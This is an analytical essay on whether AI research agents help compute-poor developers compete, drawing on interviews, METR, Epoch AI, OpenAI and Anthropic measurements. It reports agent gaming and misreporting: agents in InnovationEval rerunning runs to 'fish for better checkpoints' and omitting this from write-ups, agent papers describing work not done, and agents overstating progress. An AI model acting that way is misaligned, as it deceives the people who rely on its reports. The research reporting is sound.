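Researchers who run these experiments have first-hand knowledge of the bottleneck that company accounts don't contain. In March 2024, Forethought's interviewers asked five current or former researchers at leading AI companies to imagine replacing each employee with 30 AI copies that think 30 times as fast. This would provide 900 times as much labour, while compute for experiments and training would keep growing as before.

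Most of the five interviewees named the time and compute that experiments take as the main constraint. They thought progress might be 2 to 20 times as fast. The most cautious expected three years of progress to take two, and the most optimistic expected sixty years to take three. With compute unchanged, the formula K^0.75 × L^0.25 turns 900 times the labour into 5.5 times the research, which is well inside their range. Their answers therefore fit a σ around 1, but they are guesses, and the interviewers found all five people through their own contacts.

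The detailed findings are more encouraging for small developers than the headline finding. The researchers expected larger gains in small experiments, where writing the code often takes longer than running it. Better debugging helps large runs less, because teams usually remove most bugs at small scale first. One interviewee described fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, as limited more by talent than by compute. A developer who adapts open-weight models would therefore benefit more from cheap labour than one who trains from scratch.

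Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Compute came up as a limiting factor in 11 interviews and data in 5. Some of those who mentioned compute saw it as an engineering problem that more scale would solve, while others saw it as a physical barrier to explosive growth.

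A thought experiment suggests the opposite. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (2025) compares three imaginary companies with the same total compute, measured in years of use of one Nvidia H100 chip.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Research staff | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | today's median | today's mix | the world's 100 best |
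| Total compute | 10 million H100-years | 10 million H100-years | 10 million H100-years |

AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company whose AI researchers think 50 times as fast as people. Almost everyone expects SlowCorp, which has less research labour than NormalCorp, to achieve far less, perhaps what NormalCorp would manage in a tenth of a year. If having less labour slows progress that much, having more should speed it up, unless today's companies happen to be at the exact point where more labour stops helping. The post's guess is that AutomatedCorp would progress about 20 times as fast as NormalCorp.

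The argument gives some reason to doubt that labour hardly matters, but it doesn't establish the figure of 20. One reader objected that today's research methods developed around today's ratio of staff to chips, so SlowCorp would struggle partly because its methods don't suit its situation. That part of its difficulty doesn't show how much AutomatedCorp would gain. Another reader again raised near-frontier experiments, arguing that even a company with brilliant staff can be unable to learn about a large model from small ones.

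The post's author replied that AutomatedCorp could aim for a smaller final run, of about 10²⁵ FLOP, and run many experiments close to that size. This would cut its training compute about a thousandfold, which the author equates to losing a little over four years of algorithmic progress. A compute-poor developer is in roughly this position today. The strategy works if the developer's research is fast enough to make up those four years, and if richer rivals are not doing equally fast research at full scale.

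### Automated researchers need chips too

Forethought's scenario gave the AI copies all the compute they needed, on top of the company's normal supply. Nobody will get that extra compute in practice. AutomatedCorp uses a fifth of its compute to run its researchers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) treats the compute that runs AI researchers and the compute for their experiments as separate inputs.

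In the model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), better AI can take over more kinds of research task, but on fixed chips this only spreads the same computing power over more tasks. To get more automated researchers, a developer needs more chips or software that does the same work with less compute. Tadepalli estimates the returns on this kind of efficiency at 1.07, with a 95% range from 0.45 to 2.52, so efficiency alone is about as likely as not to increase the number of automated researchers fast enough to sustain an acceleration in AI progress. The model leaves out limits on compute for experiments, which could only make an acceleration harder.

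Chan and colleagues estimate that such a workforce could be equivalent to 20 million researchers, with an uncertainty range of 2 million to 200 million. They base this on estimates that OpenAI can generate about 10¹³ tokens a day and that a model uses about 500,000 tokens on a task that takes a researcher a day. They also assume that expert-level AI costs no more to run than today's systems.

None of these papers is about who can train frontier models, but they support an inference about it. If automated labour runs on chips, its supply follows the distribution of chips, so a developer with a tenth of the compute can run about a tenth as many automated researchers. In the earlier example, the free tool gave both developers 100 units of labour. If labour comes from compute instead, the small developer might get 100 units and the large one 1,000. The large developer then has ten times as much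 of both inputs and does ten times as much research at every value of σ, however easily labour replaces compute.

The number of people each developer had before automation does matter. The next table uses a σ of 1 and a large developer with 10 units each of compute and human labour. The smaller developer always has a tenth as much compute.

| Smaller developer's human team | Research gap with human staff | Research gap when labour comes from chips |
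|---|---|---|
| As large as the leader's | 3.2-fold | 10-fold |
| A tenth of the leader's | 10-fold | 10-fold |
| A thousandth of the leader's | 100-fold | 10-fold |

Automating research moves the gap between any two organisations towards the ratio of their compute. This helps an organisation that has chips but no research team, such as a government with a new data centre, but hurts one that has made up for a shortage of chips with unusually good researchers. The leader can now run as many good automated researchers as its chips allow, which erodes that organisation's advantage.

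The gap could also grow over time. Suppose two developers share nothing and keep their chips constant, but one can run ten times as many AI researchers on the same software. Under the equation that Chan and colleagues use, its software would in the long run become 10^(r/(1−r)) times as good as the other's, or ten times as good if r is 0.5. If r is 1 or more, the ratio would grow without limit. Copying would narrow the gap, as it does today.

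The obvious objection is that AI labour is quickly getting cheaper. Chan and colleagues cite estimates that the price of reaching a given level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task. Some of that fall comes from better hardware. Tadepalli uses an estimate that excludes hardware gains, in which the compute needed to reach a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions fell about 3.2-fold a year.

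Even if the price of AI use falls only ninefold a year, a research job that costs $1 million in AI use today would cost about $1,400 in three years. If Chan and colleagues are roughly right, a developer with a thousandth of OpenAI's capacity could run some 20,000 automated researchers, nearly four times Anthropic's entire staff. A shortage of people would then no longer keep such a developer from reaching a fixed level of capability, so the objection succeeds for that kind of access.

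At the frontier, research labour mostly can't make up for a small developer's lack of compute, because a large developer also benefits from the falling price of AI agents and can still afford ten times as many. Duplicated work reduces that advantage somewhat, since ten times as many researchers don't do ten times as much useful work. *Slow corporations* mentions 0.4 as about the harshest exponent in the literature for this effect, and at that rate they would do only 2.5 times as much. But a rich developer could also spend its chips on better or faster agents instead of more of them. The falling prices are also for a fixed level of ability. Tadepalli points out that standard models imply that enough first-year students could together outdo Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. If that is as implausible as it sounds, many of last year's cheap agents won't match a few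 of this year's best.

Laboratories may also choose not to sell access to their best agents. In 10 of the 25 interviews by Field and colleagues, researchers suggested that laboratories might keep scarce compute for their own research instead of selling access to their models. One thought that $100,000 of compute might replace $1 million in researchers' salaries, which would make the compute worth more inside the company than outside. In another 10 interviews, researchers expected financial pressure to push companies to sell access. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much compute laboratories use to run automated researchers, so outsiders can't yet measure how unequal the supply of automated labour already is.

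## Controlled tests of AI research agents

If cheap agents can make up for a shortage of researchers, a person with one rented GPU and a few thousand dollars should already be able to do some of the work of a research team. Several groups tested this in 2026. Some asked agents to speed up a training program and gave them a score that showed whether they had succeeded. Others gave agents a research question and asked experts to judge the answer. The agents did far better when they had a score to improve.

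### One GPU, overnight

In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, released autoresearch, a small program that gives a coding agent, such as Claude or Codex, a working setup for training a small language model and lets it experiment. *autoresearch* (Karpathy, 2026) has three main files. The first prepares the data and measures the results, and it never changes. The second contains the model and the training loop, and only the agent edits it. The third contains the human's instructions in plain English.

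The agent then repeats four steps:

1. Edit the training code, for example by changing the step size, the number of layers or the design of a layer.
2. Train the model for five minutes.
3. Measure the model's loss on text outside its training data.
4. Keep the edit if the loss is lower than before, and otherwise discard it.

Limiting each training run to five minutes allows about 12 experiments an hour, or 100 in a night. Some edits help the model learn more from each training step but make every step slower. Under the time limit, such an edit is kept only if the extra learning per step makes up for completing fewer steps.

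The program needs only one Nvidia GPU, so it doesn't need code for splitting work across machines. Users don't have to edit the Python code, but they do have to write sensible instructions. Karpathy had already built the set-up and chosen a measure worth improving.

Karpathy let an agent experiment for two days on nanochat, a compact open-source program for training a chatbot from scratch. The agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 changes that helped, Fortune (2026) reported. The best of 700 noisy results will probably include some changes that only look useful, but these changes, found on a model with 12 layers, also worked on one with 24. According to gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026), they cut the time nanochat takes to match OpenAI's GPT-2 by 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80, although Karpathy had already tuned the program carefully by hand. In a second round, the agent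 took ideas from another public project, added new components to the network and cut the time to 1.65 hours.

GPT-2 was close to the frontier when OpenAI announced it in 2019. In *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100*, Karpathy estimates what it cost to train the largest version on Google's TPU chips:

32 chips × 168 hours × $8 per chip-hour ≈ $43,000

By the end of January 2026, nanochat could beat GPT-2's average score on 22 tests after 3.04 hours of training on eight H100s. Renting all eight costs about $24 an hour, so the run cost $73. Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy as concluding that the cost of matching GPT-2 had fallen 600-fold in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year. At the same rental rate, a 1.65-hour run costs about $40.

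Almost all of the fall in the price of training a model of GPT-2's level came before autoresearch. Better chips, better libraries and ideas that came mostly from people cut the price from $43,000 to about $48, and the agent's two rounds cut it by another $9. A hobbyist can now afford to train such a model, but could have done so without the agent.

The savings are also worth more to developers with larger training runs than to the hobbyist. An 11% cut saves about $5 on a run of this size. If each of the 700 experiments took five minutes on one GPU, as in the public version, the GPU time cost about $175, and the hobbyist would need more than thirty training runs to recover it. On the $22 million run of 10²⁵ FLOP described earlier, an 11% cut would save $2.4 million. It is unknown whether these 20 changes would help at that size, since a 24-layer nanochat is a tiny model.

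### The NanoGPT speedrun

The project that Karpathy's agent borrowed from grew out of the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest with two years of records. Contestants use eight H100s to train a language model with 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, until its loss on a standard collection of web text falls to 3.28. The fastest time wins. Each record's code is public, so later contestants can build on it.

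From May 2024 to March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43, a 31-fold speed-up. A researcher at METR graded each record by the originality and source of its idea. Techniques taken directly from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times as fast, adaptations of existing work made it 3.0 times as fast, and inventions made it 1.6 times as fast. (Multiplying the three gives the total, apart from rounding.) Most of the progress therefore came from applying existing knowledge, as when record 12 gained 30% by switching to a new PyTorch feature. This favors a developer who wants an agent to help it catch up.

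Inventions became more common once the contestants had caught up with published research. They account for a third of the records since January 2025, compared with one of the first 20. That one was Muon, a new method for updating a network's parameters. The developers of Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, two large Chinese open-weight models, later adopted it. So a person with eight GPUs can contribute an idea to models near the frontier but still can't train such a model.

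Four of the 77 records are credited jointly to a human and an AI agent. All four agents were specialised systems that small companies had built for this kind of work, not the general coding agents that anyone can rent. One merged several steps of the loss calculation into a single piece of GPU code, and another improved how the program reads memory. A third, called Station, changed the training schedule and found that one setting had no effect in the compiled code, a bug people had missed for months.

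As of April 2026, METR rated all four contributions shallow to moderate, and none was an invention. Four records are too few to show a limit on what agents can do. If a third of recent records are inventions, four picked at random would include none about a fifth of the time. METR makes a similar point, that the agents' records look much like other recent ones. Nobody outside the companies knows how many failed attempts came before these four, how much compute the agents used, or how much humans steered them.

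### The expenditure horizon

In July 2026 METR published a test of agents on the same contest and also counted what the agents spent. METR proposed a measure called the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a human researcher achieve the same improvement. Agents tend to find a few gains quickly and then stop finding new ones, while people improve the code slowly but steadily. It is therefore better to pay for an agent when the budget is below the horizon and for a person when it is above.

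To estimate human performance, METR interviewed two prolific contestants, who thought they had spent around 140 hours on six records that together cut the time by 9.8%, or about 14 hours for each 1%. METR also had an AI model estimate the work behind every record and scaled its estimates up to match the interviews, which gave about 16 hours for each 1%. METR valued human labour at $150 an hour and rounded the cost to $2,500 for each 1%.

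It then gave six models 32 H100s each and let them spend up to about $10,000 over five days on their own running costs and experiments. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 found no improvement that a second measurement confirmed, so their horizon was $0. The other four had horizons of $600 to $3,300. The best of them, Opus 4.8, made training about 1.5% faster, and GPT-5.5 about 1% faster. At METR's rate, $10,000 of human labour would have made training 4% faster.

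The horizons are very sensitive to the assumed cost of human labour.

| Human labour for each 1% | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

METR suspects that $2,500 is too low, because it leaves out the research papers that contestants drew on and the time they spent just thinking. One of the two put this background work at about 500 hours in a year. The starting code also included some improvements made by agents, which probably made further ones harder for an agent to find. Both problems would make the true horizons longer than the headline figures.

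For a developer short of compute, the most important result may be how the agents divided their spending. Experiments took around 70 to 90% of the cost of most runs, so roughly $7,000 to $9,000 of a $10,000 run went to GPUs. The two human contestants each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on GPUs for all their records, about 25 between them. One of them told METR that ideas, not compute, had been the bottleneck. The humans thought more so that they could run fewer experiments, as a developer short of compute has to, while the agents ran experiments instead of thinking harder.

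METR's set-up caused some of that waste by giving the agents all those GPUs all the time. METR expects a better set-up to lower the cost considerably, but it doubts that the agents would have found much more, which limits how far the horizon can move. At $2,500 of human labour for each 1%, a 1.5% improvement is worth $3,750, even if the agent makes it at no cost.

The contest's maintainer reviewed the two best agents' ideas and would have accepted about 70% of them. Those ideas accounted for 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and half of GPT-5.5's. The maintainer's favourite was GPT-5.5's rewrite of the code that feeds text to the GPUs, a kind of improvement people often contribute. The maintainer would have rejected a trick from Opus 4.8 that stopped training as soon as the loss reached the target. Most of the rest was, in the maintainer's words, "mostly fiddling with knobs", and was less likely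 to help with other models.

The company Prime Intellect got a better result in the same contest. It ran a large automated search over ways of training the model and reported that its agents beat its human baseline. A larger search may help agents get past the point where METR's stopped making progress, but it again favours whoever has more chips.

### Why small models suit agents

All of these successes depended on cheap checks. Speedrun results vary slightly by chance, so METR told its agents to confirm a promising change by averaging eight runs. Eight runs, at under a minute and a half each, cost about $5 in total, while eight runs of 10²⁵ FLOP would cost about $176 million. A developer at that scale has to test changes on smaller models and hope that they also work on the larger one.

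An agent without reliable checks can easily mistake luck for progress. Suppose a change has no effect on a model's true score, and each measurement of that score has a random error with a standard deviation of one point. The best of ten measurements will be about 1.5 points too high on average. For this reason, METR's agents reported more progress than they had made, and METR discovered this only by rerunning each solution at least 40 times.

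In these tests, agents did best when the budget was small and the result was easy to check. Those conditions are closer to a small developer improving a small model than to OpenAI preparing its next one. Agents could therefore help a developer train a useful model, and perhaps reach an older level of capability. The tests provide little evidence about the frontier, because none of them involved training anything close to a frontier model.

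### Questions without a score to climb

Training a better model also means finding methods that nobody has handed over in advance. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe InnovationEval, Epoch AI's test of whether an agent can do this. Epoch AI picked a recent paper that introduced Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. It then asked two models that had never seen the paper, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a training technique of their own. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours, worth perhaps $6,000 to $9,000, and no internet access. The score was

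share of the human gain = (agent's result − baseline) ÷ (SDPO's result − baseline)

GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of SDPO's improvement over the baseline. If the baseline scored 50 points and SDPO scored 60, for example, this would be a score of 51.5. Sol's raw result was 35%, but its method slowed training, and the 15% figure compares results after similar amounts of time. The method also seems to have been copied from older ones. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

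Both agents then made their results look better by repeating nearly identical training runs and using the luckiest ones. Fable 5 wrote in its notes that it was doing this "purely to fish for better checkpoints". It barely mentioned the reruns in its write-up, and GPT-5.6 Sol did not mention them in its own.

The later runs bear more directly on small developers, who mostly want to copy methods that already work. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 came out after Epoch AI had built the test, and their training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO. Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild it but stopped after several failed experiments. Neither matched the original result, nor did Fable 5 when Epoch AI gave it the text of the paper. So an agent may not be able to reproduce a leader's method from a description alone. These runs tested only one method,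 though, and reproducing a result is much easier with the original code, which developers of small models often have.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, set an even less structured task. They used unpublished papers that two groups of researchers had submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how a model for tabular data can detect that new data differ from the old. The team gave each paper's main question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 for use of the model, separate credit for GPUs and full internet access. The two groups then graded what the agents wrote.

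They rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Yet the agents had done all the engineering, which included repairing rented GPU machines that kept crashing, running hundreds of experiments, and having other AI tools review their drafts. Humans had to fix one bug in the software that ran the agents. Before the test, nine of 11 collaborators had predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors they could not resolve, so even specialists had underestimated the agents' engineering ability.

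The agents went wrong in choosing what to do. The agent working on personas had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents started with reasonable ideas, similar to the original authors', but dropped them after weak tests on small, hand-picked or artificial data. The AI reviewers pointed out many of the problems that the human experts later raised. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of starting again.

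A bigger budget would probably not have helped the two agents, because both finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. When the team repeated the test on tables with GPT-5.6 Sol, that agent spent all the money in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left, and still made no new contribution.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, and they released the reviews and most of the logs so that others can judge. Most small developers don't need to meet the standard of a NeurIPS paper. A hospital that wants a model for its own scans needs someone to get the GPUs working and run sensible tests, and this evidence suggests that an agent can do much of that.

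The team could not test the strongest model available, Fable 5, because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research. The same limits may have reduced Fable 5's performance in InnovationEval. If laboratories routinely limit their models this way, public tests will understate what leading laboratories can do with their own agents.

A newer and larger test outside AI research had a similar outcome. For *Into the Unknown* (2026), scientists at US national laboratories supplied unpublished ideas for follow-ups to existing papers in fields such as plasma physics and computational chemistry, and set conditions that a good follow-up must meet. Nine agents wrote 15 papers each. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, usually because they described work the agent had not done or gave numbers that contradicted the agent's own records.

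Kirgis and colleagues, by contrast, found no serious misreporting in their agents' final papers. They found five cases in which a helper agent had made up or misrepresented a result, but the main agent had instructions to double-check and caught them all. Such checks are easy to add, but they can't replace an expert who knows which results are implausible. A developer that uses an agent for lack of a research team doesn't have such an expert, so an agent that is right most of the time may be worth less to that developer than to OpenAI.

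How much this holds small developers back depends on what they are trying to do. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay on the same experiment, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) expect agents to quickly make existing AI systems more efficient, because efficiency is easy to measure. That would most help developers who are trying to reach a fixed capability level. Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that such gains will speed up AI research as a whole, since the slowest parts will hold back the rest. If agents did half of the work a hundred times as fast and the other half no faster, the project would go only about twice as fast.

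### How long a task agents can handle

The best-known measure of agents' progress is METR's time horizon. METR has skilled people do a set of mostly software tasks and records how long they take. Then it gives the same tasks to a model and fits a curve to the results, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes. In its simplest form the curve is

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

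where t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. A task as long as the horizon has a 50% chance of success. If β is 1, a model with a horizon of 27 hours completes 90% of three-hour tasks and 25% of 81-hour tasks.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate that the time horizon of public models is doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 it had reached about 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. They also found that models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation tasks.

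At $150 an hour, 27 hours of skilled work costs about $4,000. A small developer gains a lot by renting an agent that does such a task half the time, provided the developer can reliably tell success from failure and rerun the agent when it fails. At least one of three independent attempts would succeed 87.5% of the time, though in practice an agent often fails in the same way twice. A developer that can't check the work has an answer that is as likely to be wrong as right.

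METR's update also included tasks that depend on judgement, and the models did worse on these, though they are improving. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, a routine part of building a model. Its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

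The horizons are less precise than they look. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a plausible systematic error could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, so a horizon of 27 hours could be anywhere from about 12 to 62. The estimate was even less precise for GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR (2026) tested earlier, in June, because it depended heavily on how METR treated suspect attempts. R&D World reported that discarding those attempts gave an estimate of 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not regard any of its figures for that model as robust.

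Naam raises a more basic objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*: tidy tasks with automatic scoring exaggerate what agents can do in real research. The strongest evidence for this comes from the leading laboratories. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, for example, reports that agents at the company completed only 46% of research tasks of two to four hours in October 2026. A small developer's work is probably messy too, so METR's figure is not a good reason to expect an agent to do three days of that work unaided.

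Even so, these tests go out of date quickly. A doubling time of 3.6 months means horizons grow about tenfold a year, and by December newer models had already replaced those used in several of the tests. The results on checkable tasks probably understate what current models can do. Results on tasks that require judgement may hold for longer, but nobody has repeated those tests often enough to know.

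Faster progress also widens the gap between the newest agents and older ones. At the seven-month doubling time METR first measured, an agent a year behind the best had a time horizon about three-tenths as long. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, its horizon is only a tenth as long. A developer that can afford only last year's agents, or can't get the newest because their makers restrict them, is therefore at a greater disadvantage than before, even though its agents are far better than any it could have rented a year earlier.

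## Measurements from inside the leading laboratories

AI companies usually use their newest agents internally before selling access to them. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both published figures on how their own researchers use agents, and Anthropic let an outside evaluator study its internal data. These figures give an idea of what automated research costs when money is hardly a limit, and how much it speeds up the leading companies. Most of the figures come from companies that sell agents and benefit from making them look useful.

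### The bill for one researcher

By mid-August 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 of agent time a day, at the prices outside customers pay. In November, OpenAI reported that the figure for October was $2,400. The table also includes September's figures from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and shows each daily figure multiplied by 250 working days.

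| 2026 | Median, per day | 90th percentile, per day | Median, per year | 90th percentile, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-August | $600 | $7,000 | $150,000 | $1.75 million |
| September | $1,500 | $11,000 | $375,000 | $2.75 million |
| October | $2,400 | $23,000 | $600,000 | $5.75 million |

At the October median, the agents cost more per person than the $350,000 or so that OpenAI pays an early-career researcher. For a hundred researchers the bill is

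100 × $2,400 × 250 = $60 million a year

That is more than a quarter of what Z.ai spent on R&D compute in a year. It is also too low for a hundred people who use agents the way OpenAI's staff do, because a few heavy users pull the average well above the median. Ten of the hundred would each use at least $23,000 a day, and another forty at least $2,400 each. Usage by those fifty alone would total about $82 million a year.

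A university group of five with $50,000 a year for agents can spend $40 per person per working day, a sixtieth of OpenAI's October median. OpenAI is giving 100,000 academic researchers free access to its most advanced ChatGPT models, which will help some of them, but it can't be giving them as much use as its own staff get. At the October median, 100,000 people would use $60 billion a year at list prices, and OpenAI's entire compute budget for 2026 is about $50 billion.

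A start-up with 20 researchers would need $12 million a year. A well-funded one could afford that but might prefer to spend the money on training. Large companies also struggle with these bills. According to IT Masters Mag's *OpenAI gasta $7,000 dólares al día por investigador en tokens*, Uber spent its annual AI budget in four months and then capped each employee's spending.

Small developers may not need to match OpenAI's spending on agents to get most of the benefit. OpenAI's researchers presumably don't pay for their own agents, so they have little reason to stop one that is only slightly useful. A developer with $40 a day to spend would keep the most valuable uses and drop the rest.

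### Why OpenAI pays less than list price

A list price normally includes a profit, and The Rundown AI points out that OpenAI has not disclosed what it pays to run its researchers' agents. But OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80%, so unless it now sells Luna at a loss, the old price was at least five times the current cost of running the model. It cut the price of GPT-5.6 Terra, a more expensive model, by only 20%, so the markup probably varies a lot between models. If running agents cost OpenAI a third of the list price, the hundred researchers' agents would cost it $20 million a year and an outside customer $60 million.

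The cost of running models is also falling, partly because of work done by the models themselves. The Tribune's *OpenAI's research organization runs 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every one workday* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol helped improve the software that serves OpenAI's models, which cut serving costs by 20%. OpenAI also plans to start using its own chip to run models by the end of the year.

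However, a chip running a researcher's agent can't serve a paying customer at the same time. When chips are scarce, the true cost of using one internally is the revenue it would otherwise have earned, which is much closer to the list price. OpenAI's economic discount is therefore smaller than the one in its accounts.

### What the agents get done

Heavy use doesn't prove that the agents produce much research, because usage is measured by running time, which includes time spent on dead ends. By mid-August, agents at OpenAI were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. A Russian summary of the November report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), gives the October figure as 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day, up from 0.5.

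Success rates are more informative. In October, agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks on their own, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the share rose from 13% to 35%. The rates vary widely with the kind of work.

| Task | Completed by agents on their own |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
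| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code to run and serve models | 25% |

OpenAI's staff can step in when an agent fails to launch a training run, which a developer without engineers can't do. In the six months to July, more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully needed a human to intervene at least once.

Agents may help small developers more than large laboratories with troubleshooting, because small developers never had a team to ask for help. Several teams at OpenAI used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell in 2026 as people asked agents instead, and one team stopped holding the sessions.

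These success rates depend on an AI classifier's judgment of whether each task succeeded, and OpenAI left out cases where the outcome was uncertain. They also depend on which tasks staff choose to delegate. The rates understate progress if staff hand over harder tasks as the models improve, and overstate it if staff learn to avoid tasks that agents fail at.

The main ideas still come mostly from people. According to the Russian summary, researchers working on safety and on the later stages of training credited humans with all the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Those working on the first stage of training had developed some ideas with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one said Codex had suggested important ones.

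### What the staff would give up for their agents

OpenAI also asked 101 research staff what their team would give up to keep its agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of the team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount.

These answers allow a rough estimate of what the agents are worth. Suppose research output is K^a × L^(1−a), where K is compute and L is labour. If both sacrifices are worth the same, then

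0.7^a = 0.6^(1−a)

which gives an a of about 0.59. Either loss would cut output to 0.7^0.59, or 81% of its former level. For the trade to break even, the agents must raise output by a factor of 1 ÷ 0.81, or about 23%.

The estimate rests on two median answers to a hypothetical question, so it could easily be far off, but it suggests that agents make up for much less compute than a small developer lacks. By the same formula, a developer with as many staff as OpenAI but a tenth of its compute would need agents that raised its output almost fourfold to catch up, even if OpenAI used no agents itself.

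### Anthropic's code and an $18,000 experiment

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

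Thomas Kwa of METR argues that if other work is a strict bottleneck, faster coding can raise even the amount of code only so far. If researchers spent half their time coding, and every project needed coding and other work in fixed proportions, making coding instant would let them do twice as many projects and write twice as much code. An eightfold rise in code therefore means that the proportions have changed, perhaps because people now write code they would not have bothered with before. In April, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes to reduce one type of error, which the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years.

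Anthropic also reports a 76% success rate on its most open-ended coding tasks, up 50 percentage points in six months, with a Claude model judging success. This rate is not directly comparable to OpenAI's 35% because the two companies used different tasks and different definitions of success.

A test of research judgement is more relevant to small developers. Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed a model the work up to that point, and asked it what to do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared the suggestions with the researchers' choices. It preferred those from Mythos Preview, Anthropic's best model at the time, in 64% of cases. But at 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Agents' advice should therefore help most where researchers often choose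 badly, so it probably helps inexperienced teams more than Anthropic's own.

In another experiment, Anthropic had agents work on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of a performance gap that they recovered:

(result − weak supervisor's performance) ÷ (strong model's performance when trained on correct answers − weak supervisor's performance)

Two human researchers recovered 23% of the gap in about a week. Their time would have cost about $12,000 at the $150 an hour that METR uses for skilled labour. The agents recovered 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, for about $18,000 in compute, which many universities could afford. However, humans had chosen the problem and built the scoring system, and the result did not carry over cleanly to models as large as the ones Anthropic sells.

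### How much faster Anthropic is moving

The only detailed outside check covers Anthropic. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November, after 11 weeks of work. METR saw data on training compute, algorithmic efficiency and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 staff. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes long passages from the assessment in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

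METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

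METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though with great uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If that is right, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old rate without AI's help. Other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. The benchmarks may also exaggerate the improvement, because they consist of tasks that are easy to check, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow.

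Anthropic's staff gave much higher estimates. In informal polls on the company's chat system, those using its best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence. In May, it had also criticised Anthropic's use of an earlier staff survey, partly because of the survey's small sample and the way it framed the questions. The higher figure does not necessarily conflict with the lower one. If agents sped up 55% of the work twelvefold and the rest not at all, the work as a whole would go about twice as fast.

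OpenAI's figures suggest a smaller change. On its internal version of the same index, frontier models had improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. That is 17% higher than Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. The comparison probably understates any acceleration because the two periods overlap.

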